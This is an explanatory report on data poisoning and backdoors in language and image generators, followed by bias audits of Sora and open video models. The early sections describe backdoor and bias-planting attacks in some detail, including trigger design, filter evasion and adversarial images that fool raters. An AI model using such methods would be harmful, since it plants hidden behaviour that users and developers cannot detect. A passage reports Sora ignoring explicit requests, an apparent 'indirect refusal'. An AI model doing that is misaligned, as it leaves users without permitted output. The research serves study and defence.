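*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where mixing suspect data with plenty of clean data strengthens the effect of any poison instead of diluting it.

Their main experiment builds on an earlier finding that a model can pick up behaviors from another copy of itself through unrelated data. They instructed an open model with 8 billion weights to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the team added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of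 the others.

More training alone did not explain this. Training on only the poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture still produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced German at most 4 percent of the time. Removing the name from the prompts reduced the effect to zero, as did replacing the clean lists with general questions and answers. The second result suggests that the clean data has to resemble the poison in everything but the trigger.

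Clarke and colleagues found the same thing in a small image classifier. They put a white patch on pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. With 500 of these pictures in the training data, the classifier called a patched 5, 6, 8 or 9 a 7 in 9.8 percent of tests. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch, it did so in 60.5 percent.

A possible explanation is that the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. The number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German, and it attributes the habit mostly to the task, the more prominent feature. Clean examples of the same task without German rule that out, and the name gets the credit. Their simple model of this gives the share of the habit that the copy picks up as

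$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a perfect match. The constant $a$ describes how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task, and $c$ describes how strongly it resists linking the habit to the trigger. With the team's illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give $L \approx 0.03$. Adding 100,000 matching clean lists raises $L$ to about 0.76.

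As $n_c$ grows, $L$ approaches $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. That fits the 250-document result. A web crawl always contains vast numbers of ordinary documents without the trigger, which already provide the contrast, so more clean text changes little. The link to the 250-document result is speculative, because Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining. They also worked mainly with two small language models, and the German habit did not appear when they used a simpler training algorithm.

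These results are consistent with the evidence that clean training after poisoning can weaken a backdoor. Here the clean examples were mixed with the poisoned ones during training, and they helped the model learn what the trigger was.

The finding is a problem for developers who buy data from several suppliers and check each batch separately. A batch of recordings with a faint click could pass when a test model trains on it alone, then produce a backdoor once the developer adds clean recordings of the same kind. Training a test model on the combined data is safer, but it costs more and the developer still has to guess the trigger.

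A safety method can also poison a model. Some developers train a model on examples of cheating paired with an instruction to cheat, so that it will not cheat without the instruction. In one test, Clarke and colleagues trained a model on such examples alone, and 6.7 percent of its answers under that instruction were misaligned. When clean examples made up 80 percent of the mixture, the share rose to 15.7 percent. Under an ordinary instruction it stayed at 4.5 percent, so a routine safety test would have missed the change.

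They suggest removing whatever marks a batch's origin, such as a distinctive template, before mixing it with other batches. They have not tested this remedy, and it would help only if the developer thinks to remove the feature that the attacker uses as a trigger.

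## Bias planted on purpose in image generators

Users can easily recognise gibberish and false transcripts as errors, but an attacker can also plant a bias that looks like an ordinary flaw of AI models, by tying a job or a nationality to one kind of person. Researchers have done this to image generators by poisoning either the pictures a generator learns from or the ratings developers use in preference tuning.

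### Two ordinary words as a trigger

Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, used a method they call B² to plant biases in two versions of Stable Diffusion. A pair of common words, such as "doctor" and "reading", triggers the bias, so someone who asks for a doctor reading a chart sets it off without knowing. The poisoned model still draws that scene, but the doctor is dark-skinned far more often than in the original model's images.

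To make the poisoned training data, the team had GPT-4 write prompts containing both trigger words and the trait, and had the commercial generator Midjourney draw them. They then deleted the trait from each caption. The caption for a picture of a dark-skinned doctor reading, for example, still correctly describes a doctor reading. A model trained on 400 of these image-caption pairs learns to associate dark skin with the two trigger words together. The team also added 400 normal pictures for each trigger word on its own, to teach the model not to add the trait when only one appears.

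Accurate captions also let most poisoned pairs pass a common filter. LAION discarded pairs whose text and image matched poorly, and about four in five of the poisoned pairs met LAION-400M's threshold.

The team tested six traits related to politics, age, gender, race and objects. For each trait and each kind of prompt, they generated 6,000 images and used an AI model to check for the trait. The AI model agreed with human judges on 97.6 percent of images for skin colour and 90.4 percent for a top hat. The table shows the share of images with the trait, with the unaltered image generator's share in brackets.

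| Trigger words | Planted trait | Both words | One word only (average) | Neither word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing | Bald, with a red tie | 64.6% (12.0%) | 9.8% (4.4%) | 0% (0%) |
| Chinese, eating | Old | 68.8% (43.9%) | 36.2% (27.6%) | 14.1% (12.2%) |
| professor, cinematic | Female | 68.5% (8.6%) | 48.8% (15.3%) | 7.0% (6.4%) |
| president, writing | Yellow wall | 50.2% (13.5%) | 21.7% (19.9%) | 6.8% (6.8%) |
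| doctor, reading | Dark skin | 80.8% (18.2%) | 32.6% (13.2%) | 7.7% (7.3%) |
| Einstein, writing | Top hat | 47.4% (6.9%) | 9.9% (6.6%) | 4.5% (3.5%) |

Naseh and colleagues say that the biases increase four to eight times, but this holds for four of the six. The bias toward old age increased only 1.6 times, because the untouched model already drew old people in 44 percent of these images.

The rates were higher, about 94 percent on average, when the team repeated one simple prompt 1,000 times. An attacker might prefer the lower rates, since users are more likely to notice a trait that appears every time.

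The poisoned models matched their prompts about as well as the originals did. Their scores on a standard measure of how well a picture fits its prompt were always within 0.2 of the originals' scores, and all the scores fell between about 19 and 22. This measure is a reasonable guide to whether users would complain, but it does not fully test image quality.

Requiring a second trigger word did not always hide the bias. When prompts included "professor" but not "cinematic", the poisoned model drew women in 59.7 percent of images, compared with 14.7 percent for the original. An auditor who routinely tests job titles would have noticed the change.

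The team puts the cost of the 400 poisoned pairs at $12.80 to $17.80, and the published version of its paper, *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (2025), gives $10 to $15. Neither estimate includes the clean pictures or the computing power for fine-tuning.

Unlike the video experiments, B² includes a test that keeps the amount of poison fixed as the clean set grows, mixing the same 400 poisoned pictures into sets of 10,000 to 200,000. Even when they made up only 0.2 percent of the data, the bias rate stayed significantly above the untouched model's. This is consistent with the 250-document result for text, although staying above the baseline is a weaker finding than a constant success rate. Fine-tuning a poisoned model again on up to 50,000 clean pictures lowered the bias rate, but not to its original level.

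### Poisoning the ratings

Preference tuning usually comes after fine-tuning, so it can undo some of this damage. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) poisoned a version of Stable Diffusion so that it drew Donald Trump when a prompt mentioned a joker. Preference tuning with clean ratings gradually weakened the backdoor. They then attacked preference tuning itself with a method called BadReward.

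A survey of 14 image generators released from mid-2023 to the end of 2025 found that five report preference tuning, five do not, and four are unclear. The five that report it were released in August 2025 or later by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Meituan. The unclear cases are models from Google, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs. Preference tuning therefore looks standard among developers of recent models who describe their training, while the others may or may not use it.

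BadReward has two threat models. In the stronger one, the attacker controls the ratings and marks pictures with the trait as better whenever the prompt contains the trigger. In the weaker one, the attacker can only submit pairs of pictures, and honest people choose between them, so the attacker needs a picture that people like for ordinary reasons but that still teaches the model the trait.

Such a picture exploits the image encoder, a network that turns pictures into numbers for the rest of the system. The attacker starts with a good picture $x_b$, say of a chief executive with a full head of hair, and a second picture $x_t$ of a bald one. Software then looks for a picture $x$ that solves

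$$\min_x \; \| g(x) - g(x_t) \|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \| x - x_b \|_\infty \le \tfrac{8}{255}$$

where $g$ is the encoder. The condition means that no pixel value may change by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255. The result looks like the executive with hair, but its encoding is close to that of the bald one. The attacker pairs it with a worse picture. Raters choose the better-looking one, and training then rewards the features of baldness. The attacker has to know which encoder the developer uses, which is plausible because many developers build on public ones.

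Duan and colleagues poisoned roughly 900 of about 45,000 comparisons, or 2 percent. They tried six combinations of trigger and trait on two models, each with two methods of preference tuning.

| Trigger | Planted trait | Before poisoning | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | Bald | 5% and 9% | 54% to 92% |
| Attractive lady | Black skin | 2% and 2% | 52% to 88% |
| Old | Glasses | 27% and 8% | 84% to 97% |
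| Traffic accident | Blood | 3% and 5% | 41% to 93% |
| Fruit | Strawberry | 9% and 6% | 79% to 97% |
| Cat | Anime style | 4% and 0% | 2% to 83% |

The anime-cat attack had success rates of only 2 and 16 percent on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with the two tuning methods. That model almost never draws flat cartoon cats, so Duan and colleagues suspect the poisoned ratings had little to reinforce. If they are right, an attacker can more easily use ratings to exaggerate a stereotype the model already has than to introduce something new.

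In a small blind study, raters preferred the doctored picture in 91.7 percent of 120 pairs and flagged only one as odd. Six statistical detectors each caught fewer than 7 percent of the poisoned pairs when set to flag 1 percent of clean pairs. Two safety filters on the finished images had almost no effect on any planted trait except blood, because a picture of a bald executive, for example, contains nothing unsafe.

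The weakest part of the case is the assumption that an attacker can reach the rating workforce, which Duan and colleagues call a premise, "not a verifiable fact". If a developer generates both pictures itself and only pays people to choose between them, an outsider cannot submit a doctored one. The attacker would have to recruit raters or get into the supplier's systems. The Mercor breach makes the second route plausible, though the reports describe stolen data, not altered ratings. Some developers now use AI judges instead of people, and the team did not test whether those judges would choose the doctored pictures. An attacker might find it easier to publish a poisoned set of ratings and wait for developers to download it.

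### An attempt to find and remove planted bias

In *AutoDebias*, Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025) used the B² method to poison 17 copies of Stable Diffusion 2 and then tried to repair them. The planted traits included dark skin, old age, cowboy hats, tattoos and Nike shirts. Their system shows an AI model several pictures made from one prompt and has it list traits that the prompt did not ask for, along with alternatives. If a doctor always wears a bandana, for example, it might suggest a surgical cap. The system then trains the generator to favour the alternatives, alternating this with ordinary training that preserves its other abilities.

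Given ten pictures, the system identified the planted trait with 91.6 percent accuracy, compared with 31.1 percent for an earlier tool designed for natural bias. Repairing the model cut the average share of pictures with the planted trait from 86–90 percent to 12–20 percent, depending on which of three AI judges assessed them. Cowboy hats, one of the planted traits, still appeared in at least 40 percent of pictures after the repair. The judges' results also varied widely. For skin colour, one judge detected the planted trait in 6.7 percent of the repaired model's pictures and another in 43.3 percent.

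According to the supplement to the conference version, *AutoDebias* (2026), the detector's instructions included the sentence "The given images must contain biases". The detection test used five of the poisoned cases, with the trigger words in the prompts. The 91.6 percent therefore measures how well the system names a bias known to be present. The test doesn't show how often the system would wrongly report bias in a clean model.

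The system counts a trait as a bias when it appears more often than expected by a set margin. The supplement reports that the system mistakes ordinary associations for planted ones at a margin of 0.2 or less and misses real backdoors at 0.4 or more. The main paper gives the margin as 0.6, but the supplement gives it as 0.3 and reports that at 0.6 the planted traits remained in 62 percent of pictures. Cai and colleagues also left out some combinations that match reality, such as farmers in cowboy hats, where planted bias is hardest to separate from inherited bias.

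Repair may also make the planted trait rarer than it was before the attack, because the training reduces the trait without aiming for its original rate. The unmodified Stable Diffusion 2 drew dark-skinned doctors in 18.2 percent of Naseh and colleagues' test images, while one judge found them in 6.7 percent after repair. This comparison is rough because the prompts and judges differed.

### Telling planted bias from inherited bias

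An auditor cannot tell from a model's outputs alone whether someone planted a bias on purpose. Suppose 69 percent of a model's pictures of Chinese people eating show old people. The rate for the untouched model was 44 percent, but the auditor may not know that, and the pictures do not show which of them were affected by the poison. A more sensitive test of the outputs would not help, because the same training run would have produced the same weights if a developer had innocently collected the same 400 pictures with the same captions. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor would need to know who supplied the pictures and why.

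The size of a skew is also a poor guide to whether someone planted it. In *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), Vice, Akhtar and colleagues gave gender-neutral prompts to several unmodified generators. In the output of one of them, Kandinsky, their software detected a man 2,033 times and a woman 536 times.

**The trigger's behaviour.** An odd pattern is better evidence than a large skew. There are many innocent reasons for a model to draw male engineers, but hardly any for it to put a top hat on Einstein mainly when he is writing. For a two-word trigger, an auditor can measure the jump

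$$J = r_{12} - \max(r_1, r_2)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rates of the trait with each word alone and $r_{12}$ is the rate with both. In Naseh and colleagues' data, $J$ for the dark-skinned doctor is 46.9 points in the poisoned model and 1.6 in the untouched one. For the female professor it is only 8.8 points, because the bias had spread to the single words. The untouched model reaches 11.8 points for old Chinese people, so any threshold that cleared all the untouched models would miss this planted bias.

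The auditor also has to find the pair of words that triggers the bias first. A thousand nouns and a thousand verbs make a million pairs, so testing each pair with 20 pictures would take 20 million. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post about text models, reports that recovering the trigger was hard even in simple test models. Some attacks have no trigger. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) describes poisoned training pictures that make a generator add a company's logo without any particular words in the prompt.

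Running the same prompts on different saved versions of a model can show when it acquired a bias. Vice and colleagues did this in a controlled experiment, comparing four public generators with copies in which they had planted brands such as Starbucks. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion can compare it with the original. If the share of generated doctors with dark skin rose from 18 to 81 percent, that would indicate that the fine-tuning caused the change. It would not prove intent, because an unbalanced set of training pictures chosen without malice could have the same effect. If someone poisoned the model during pretraining, there may be no clean version to compare with.

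The method of attack also affects how noticeable the change is. In Duan and colleagues' experiments, poisoned fine-tuning pictures raised every trait above its normal rate within the first 128 of 768 examples. Poisoned ratings raised the traits gradually, which would make the cause harder to trace to one stage.

Records of where each file came from are the best evidence of who planted a bias. Naseh and colleagues searched LAION-400M and found 1,005 captions that mentioned both a president and writing, only one of which came with a picture of a bald president in a red tie. If 400 more such pictures arrived from a few new accounts, they would stand out to anyone who searched for those two words, but without a reason to run that search, nobody would notice them among 400 million others.

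Records of training data would not reveal a bias that someone added afterwards. *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a plug-in module that biases a finished generator without retraining it. Records are also weak evidence against the company that keeps them, and Naseh and colleagues list the company among the possible attackers. A signed list of data files, made before training, would at least stop a company from quietly changing its records after a complaint.

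### Outside the laboratory and beyond still images

There is no publicly confirmed case of B², BadReward or a similar planted bias outside the laboratory. The researchers made all the poisoned models in these studies. The lack of confirmed cases is fairly weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful attack would look like the bias that image generators already have.

B² and BadReward have also been demonstrated only on still images. Backdoors work in video generators and in models that take speech as input, but the experiments described earlier did not plant a demographic bias in generated people or voices. An attacker would have had little opportunity to use BadReward on Clark and colleagues' voice model, because software, not outside raters, chose between the model's own recordings.

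B² may also transfer poorly to video. The attack depends on captions that leave out the planted trait, but a captioning model that described each clip in detail would mention the bald head and the red tie, so the generator would learn to link these features to the words for them instead of to the president. The attack would work best with traits that captioning models tend to leave out.

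## Gender and race in videos made by Sora and open models

A video generator can depict people in stereotyped ways even if no one has poisoned its training data. Researchers and journalists have tested OpenAI's Sora for this bias by entering prompts that don't specify gender or race and recording who appears. They could use Sora only through its website, so their results reflect the whole product, including anything OpenAI's software did to a prompt before the model received it. Researchers can study open models more closely by comparing a model before and after one stage of training.

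### Counting who appears

Nadeem, Sohail and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models*, gave Sora 12 short prompts, such as "A doctor working" and "An attractive person", and ran each ten times. They counted the men and women in the resulting 120 five-second clips themselves. All the nurses and secretaries were women and all the muscular people were men. CEOs, confident people and rational people were mostly men, while attractive, frail, shy and emotional people were mostly women. The clips for "ugly" were balanced between men and women. The researchers describe doctors as "somewhat balanced" in their results but group them with CEOs as mostly male in their discussion.

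Ten runs are enough to detect a strong skew but not to measure it. A model that showed men and women equally often would produce ten men in about one of every 1,000 sets of ten runs. A model that showed men 75 percent of the time would do so in about one of every 18 sets, so a result of ten men could easily come from a model that shows men 80 or 90 percent of the time.

In 2025 WIRED ran a larger test of Sora, with 25 prompts run ten times each. Landymore summarises the results in *OpenAI’s Sora Has a Small Problem With Being Hugely Racist and Sexist*. Sora's pilots, CEOs and professors were all men, and its flight attendants, receptionists and nurses were all women. When a prompt did not mention race, nearly everyone was clearly Black or white. Gay couples were almost always attractive white men in their late twenties with the same hairstyles.

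WIRED found that Sora did not carry out some explicit requests. Seven of ten clips for "a fat person running" showed someone who was plainly not fat, and seven of ten clips of "an interracial couple" showed two Black people. When the prompt asked for one Black and one white partner, half the clips still showed a Black couple, with one person in a white shirt and the other in a black one. Sora had apparently applied the colour words to the clothes, so this may be a failure to follow instructions as much as a stereotype. A researcher quoted by WIRED described the missing fat runners as an "indirect refusal". This might come from the training data or from strict content moderation, and an outside test can't distinguish the two.

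### How the VEAT score works

Counting by eye is slow and covers only what the counters choose to record. Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026) automated the comparison with the Video Embedding Association Test (VEAT) in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*. They entered prompts by hand and collected 3,660 Sora clips in 122 sets of 30. Most of the prompts about people specified a face on a grey background.

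The software takes 20 frames from each five-second clip. CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same numerical space, turns each frame into a vector, a long list of numbers. The average of the 20 vectors represents the clip. Clips with similar content should have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar their directions are, and a value of 1 means they are the same.

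The researchers then choose two sets of reference clips, $A$ and $B$. For a clip with vector $v$, the score is its average closeness to the first set minus its average closeness to the second. With $n$ clips in each set, this is

$$s(v) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{a \in A} \cos(v, a) - \sum_{b \in B} \cos(v, b)\right)$$

To compare two groups of clips, $X$ and $Y$, they take the difference between the groups' average scores and divide it by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of all the scores together:

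$$d = \frac{\bar{s}_X - \bar{s}_Y}{\sigma}$$

Suppose $A$ contains clips of pleasant things and $B$ clips of unpleasant ones. A clip of a woman has an average closeness of 0.60 to $A$ and 0.56 to $B$, so its score is 0.04. A second woman's clip scores 0.02, and two men's clips score 0.02 and 0.00. The averages are 0.03 for the women and 0.01 for the men, a gap of 0.02. The standard deviation $\sigma$ of the four scores is about 0.014, so $d$ is about 1.4. By the usual convention, anything above 0.8 is a large effect. Because $d$ measures the gap relative to the spread of the scores, it can be large even when the gap itself is small. With groups of equal size, $d$ cannot go above 2, because the gap between the groups also increases $\sigma$.

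For a single job, the test compares one group of clips with reference sets of men and women, or of white and Black people. It divides the job's average score by the spread of its scores. A positive result means the clips are closer to those of men or white people.

#### What VEAT found in Sora

As a check, Sun and colleagues first measured associations that most people share. Flowers scored as more pleasant than insects ($d = 1.54$) and musical instruments as more pleasant than weapons (1.18). Faces of white people were closer to clips of pleasant concepts such as love and peace, and further from clips of murder and filth, than faces of Black people were ($d = 1.13$). Women scored as more pleasant than men (1.07). The gap between white and Black men was larger (1.41), but the gap between white and Black women was not significant.

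Across 17 occupations, the gender scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of men in each occupation's US workforce, and the race scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the share of white workers. Across seven awards (the six Nobel Prizes and the Turing Award for computing), the correlations were 0.88 with the share of male winners and 0.99 with the share of winners who are not Black.

The 0.99 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends almost entirely on the Literature Prize and the Peace Prize. The share of winners who are not Black is 97 percent for Literature and 89 percent for Peace, but at least 99 percent for each of the other five awards. The occupation figures are much better evidence because the shares vary widely. A correlation also shows only that Sora's skews have about the same order as the real ones, so it could be near 1 even if Sora doubled every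 imbalance.

#### What the score can miss

The test failed badly on doctors. Human raters saw a man in more than 27 of the 30 clips, yet the gender score was −0.04, close to zero. The reference clips showed men and women in ordinary clothes, but CLIP's vectors also reflect coats, glasses and other things that mark a doctor. When the team used male and female doctors as the references, the score rose above 0.8. The scores for engineers and software developers had the same problem. An auditor who relied on the original scores would have found no gender bias in the doctor clips.

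CLIP may also add errors. It learned from images and text on the web, so it may place dark-skinned faces closer to unpleasant scenes no matter how the video was made. Researchers using VEAT would then mistake CLIP's association for Sora's. Dim lighting in the clips of murder and grief might also bring them closer to darker faces. The flower and weapon checks don't rule this out, because they contain no faces. Human raters confirmed the direction of the significant job and award results, but nobody appears to have rated the faces for pleasantness. Running the same test on real footage of matched faces would show how much of the gap comes from CLIP. Until someone does that, the job results deserve more trust than the pleasantness results.

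VEAT also averages the frames, which discards their order, so a clip of a person walking gets the same vector when played in reverse. This hardly matters for a face on a grey background, and the team checked its main findings against clips of librarians shelving books and pilots talking to air traffic control. But the score cannot represent who does what, or in which order.

### Asking Sora for diversity

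Nadeem and colleagues tried to get female CEOs as well as male ones by adding "It could be male or female" to the prompt, but all ten clips still showed men. When the prompt named the gender, as in "a male nurse", the clips showed that gender.

Sun and colleagues added a sentence to each job and award prompt asking for unbiased output that "does not rely on stereotypes". This moved the scores towards women and Black people almost regardless of their starting point. Jobs associated with men and white people moved closer to neutral, but nurses and elementary school teachers, already mostly women, moved further from it. Clips of janitors and postal workers went from leaning slightly white to leaning Black, although about 60 percent of Americans in those jobs are white and about 20 percent are Black. The Peace Prize went from −0.10 to about −0.25 on the gender scale. The added sentence seems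 to have had the same effect as asking for more women and Black people, which reduces bias only where they were underrepresented.

A request for balance applies to a set of clips, but the model makes each clip without information about the others. A clip of a male CEO is consistent with a prompt that says "It could be male or female". The software around the model could solve this by choosing a gender at random and adding it to the prompt, since explicit instructions about gender seem to work. OpenAI told WIRED it was researching changes to users' prompts as well as to its training data. Such software needs a set rate for choosing each group, and it has to recognise prompts that already determine a person's gender or race, such as a scene about a particular historical figure.

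### From preference data to finished clips

In open models, researchers can look for the source of the male default, which *FAIRT2V* (2026) traces mainly to the text encoder. For 16 occupations, it compares the encoding of a neutral prompt with encodings of the same prompt for a man and for a woman. The neutral encoding is often closer to one of the two, and this lean correlates with the gender shown in the finished videos. Because the encoded prompt guides every denoising step, a small lean can affect the video repeatedly.

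Preference tuning can later change a video generator's bias. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025; not the AutoDebias team) traces bias through the three steps of this tuning: people compare pairs of images, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the video generator until its frames score well with the reward model.

The team built its prompts from 42 verbs, such as baking, fishing and reading, in the form "A person is baking cookies". Some named no ethnicity and others named one of seven. Each model made ten clips per prompt. Three vision-language models labelled the person's apparent gender and ethnicity in 16 frames of each clip, and the majority decided. On 400 clips checked by people, the labels correlated with human judgements at 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity. The main gender measure is

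$$\text{PBS}_G = \frac{N_{\text{man}} - N_{\text{woman}}}{N_{\text{man}} + N_{\text{woman}}}$$

which runs from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). The share of men is $(1 + \text{PBS}_G)/2$, so 0.5 means three men for every woman.

#### Raters and reward models

Raters choosing between images of a man and a woman favoured men for 18 of 26 verbs in the preference dataset HPDv2, and women for 11 of 18 verbs in another, Pick-a-Pic. Both results are fairly weak evidence of a general preference. A fair coin would land heads 11 or more times in 18 tosses about a quarter of the time. White people appeared in 43 percent of the preferred images in HPDv2 and 40 percent in Pick-a-Pic, but this may partly reflect how many white people the image generators depicted.

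The reward models differed much more clearly. Cai and colleagues generated pictures of men and women doing the same things and had each reward model score them against a prompt that referred only to a "person". HPSv2.0, trained on HPDv2, scored the men 0.60 standard deviations higher on average. PickScore, trained on Pick-a-Pic, scored the women 0.12 higher, and HPSv2.1, whose training data is unpublished, scored them 0.10 higher. CLIP, which all three are based on, also slightly favored women (0.07).

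#### The tuned generators

The team then tuned one open video generator with each reward model. The table gives the share of men in clips from prompts that named an ethnicity, the share of white people in clips from prompts that did not, and the share of clips whose labels stayed the same in all 16 frames.

| Video generator | Men | White people | Gender steady | Ethnicity steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
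| Before tuning | 90% | 89% | 88.5% | 56.7% |
| Tuned with HPSv2.0 | 96% | 87% | 98.3% | 70.5% |
| Tuned with HPSv2.1 | 61% | 93% | 94.4% | 83.3% |
| Tuned with PickScore | 69% | 88% | 94.1% | 75.6% |

The column for white people in the table above differs from the paper's account. Cai and colleagues define an ethnic group's score as its share of clips minus one seventh, the equal share for seven groups. A group that never appears should therefore score −0.14, but the published values go down to −0.43. These values add up correctly if the software subtracted an equal share among only the groups that appeared, and the table assumes this. The paper reports that the overrepresentation of white people fell sharply after tuning with HPSv2.0, from 0.64 to 0.37. With this correction, their share hardly changed. It rose with HPSv2.1, which the paper credits with improving the balance.

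Preference tuning does not always strengthen gender bias. Tuning with HPSv2.0 increased it, while tuning with the other two reward models cut the share of men by more than 20 points. A slight preference for women in the reward model was enough to cause this drop, probably because tuning applies the preference repeatedly. Because the skew changed during tuning, the text encoder cannot fully explain it, at least if the encoder stayed frozen, as is standard.

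The reward model's preference does not reliably predict the outcome, however. The team also tested two tuned generators that other developers had published. One of them, T2V-Turbo, was tuned with HPSv2.1 and two video reward models, and the share of men in its videos rose from 88 to 92 percent. The video reward models may have outweighed HPSv2.1, but the team did not test them separately.

To see how far they could steer the result, Cai and colleagues trained one reward model always to prefer men and another always to prefer women, each on 2.94 million pairs. Tuning with the first gave 98 percent men, and tuning with the second still gave 65 percent men. This method could let developers correct a skew or attackers introduce one, much as Duan and colleagues did with image ratings.

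Tuning with any of the three reward models made the depicted person's appearance more consistent within a clip. Before tuning, the person's apparent ethnicity changed at some point in more than 40% of clips. The study describes the generator tuned with HPSv2.0 as better at being biased, since it shows more men and shows them more consistently. That description is fair for HPSv2.0, but consistency also rose when tuning reduced the share of men. Any developer would want to fix a face that drifts between ethnicities, and doing so makes every depiction clearer, whether or not it is stereotyped. Some of the measured gain may also come from sharper faces, which the labelling models can classify more easily.

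### What a moving picture adds

A generator could show equal numbers of men and women but have the men perform surgery while the women hand them instruments. Counting faces would miss this. Cai and colleagues specify an action but only one actor in each prompt, so they can't measure who acts on whom either.

Movement can also carry a stereotype. When WIRED requested clips of a disabled person, every one showed someone in a wheelchair who stayed in place. A still image would show the wheelchair but not the lack of movement. Generators can also get a culture's movements wrong. The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026) reports that none of the videos from the leading platforms showed the dances its journalists had requested. The test measured accuracy rather than bias, but a generator that replaces a particular tradition with generic dancing leaves out the people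 who practise it.

In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, Park, Min and colleagues (2026) used 140 prompts, half in English and half in Korean, that each describe two people without saying which of them did what. In one, an optometrist and a truck driver help a church raise money, and one of them mixes up dates and forgets tasks. Six image models turned each prompt into a photo, a storyboard and a four-panel comic. The researchers marked whether each picture assigned the trait according to the stereotype, against it, or not at all.

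The table shows averages across the four commercial models. For stereotyped pictures, these averages are up to 1.4 points higher than the study's own. The last column shows the share of stereotyped pictures among those that assigned the trait to someone.

| Format | Stereotyped | Against the stereotype | Neutral | Stereotyped, if it took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 26% | 11% | 62% | 70% |
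| Storyboard | 37% | 25% | 38% | 59% |
| Comic | 44% | 37% | 18% | 54% |

Park and colleagues conclude that stories reveal biases that photos hide. The share of stereotyped pictures does rise, so viewers will see more of them, but the last column falls to little better than chance. Much of the increase comes from models having to choose who fails in a comic, whereas a photo can show two people standing together. The two open models in the study stayed neutral in about 94 percent of cases, but this isn't evidence of fairness, since it was largely because they followed the prompts poorly.

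The same team made 24 videos with Sora 2 Pro and Google's Veo 3.1, using three of these stories. Fourteen clips matched the stereotype and 10 went against it. The results depended on the story. The younger of two job candidates was the creative one in seven of eight clips, but the nurse was more dependent than the blind person in seven of eight. Eight clips per story are too few to show much about how often either model stereotypes people in general.

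When the nurse depended on someone, it was usually a supervisor at work, while the blind person needed help making coffee or walking down the street. In the comics, the truck driver failed out of confusion and the optometrist because of a heavy workload. Veo added canned laughter after the truck driver's failure. A test that recorded only who failed would have missed these differences. Sound also gives each character a voice, which can carry its own biases.

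### Which standard to judge by

The studies use three standards for deciding whether a skew counts as bias. Sun and colleagues compare Sora's output with US workforce statistics, Cai and colleagues compare the output of generators with equal shares, and Park and colleagues compare each picture with what the prompt left open.

Judging videos against workforce statistics favors accuracy. Someone who asks for a crowd of airline pilots probably expects it to resemble real pilots, and a fixed external figure prevents auditors from choosing a target that suits them. But the figures differ by country and decade, and Sora had users all over the world. A generator can also meet this standard while showing children the same imbalances that others are working to change, and there are no useful statistics for prompts such as "a confident person".

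Equal shares suit prompts about activities that everyone does, such as reading or sleeping. They need no statistics and allow direct comparisons between models. Cai and colleagues use them only as a diagnostic baseline and do not claim that the real world is balanced or that every video should be. For ethnicity, the target depends on how researchers divide people up. Cai and colleagues use seven groups, with East Asian and Southeast Asian people in separate groups but all Black people in one. The equal share for Asian people is therefore twice that for Black people, even without counting Indian people.

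The third standard is that a generator should respect the user by not deciding what the prompt leaves open. If a prompt doesn't say who was incompetent, the generator shouldn't make it the truck driver. This standard works for any trait and needs no population data. But a clip of "a pilot" has to show somebody, and a story about a failure has to show who failed. In those cases the standard only makes sense across many clips, and it requires stereotyped and opposite versions to appear about equally often.

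Many of the findings on Sora hold under more than one standard. The table compares some of them with the 2024 US figures that Sun and colleagues collected. The last column gives the chance of a result at least this skewed if Sora had picked people at random from the workforce.

| Job | Women in the US workforce | Women in Sora's clips | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilot | 5.2% | 0 of 10 (WIRED) | 59% |
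| Nurse | 86.8% | 10 of 10 (WIRED) | 24% |
| Professor (postsecondary teacher) | 47.5% | 0 of 10 (WIRED) | 0.2% |
| Doctor | 36.7% | At most 2 of 30 (Sun and colleagues) | 0.02% |

The videos of pilots and nurses are biased if the standard is equal shares, but unremarkable if the standard is the actual workforce. The videos of professors and doctors are biased by either standard, so OpenAI could not have defended them as accurate. Nadeem and colleagues described doctors as "somewhat balanced," but they used a different prompt and only ten clips. Ignoring an explicit request, as with the fat runners, is wrong by any standard. A developer could therefore fix much of this without settling which standard is right, starting with jobs where the generator exaggerates the real imbalance and descriptions it does not follow.

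### Sora's end and the models that remain

The Sora audits by Nadeem, Sun and WIRED cannot be repeated. All three tested the original model, which OpenAI replaced with Sora 2 in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the website and app closed on April 26, 2026, and API access was scheduled to end on September 24. In October, PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI was in talks to let a start-up use and customise Sora. The report did not specify whether the start-up would receive the weights. If it did, it would also get any skews in them, without the software OpenAI used alongside the model.

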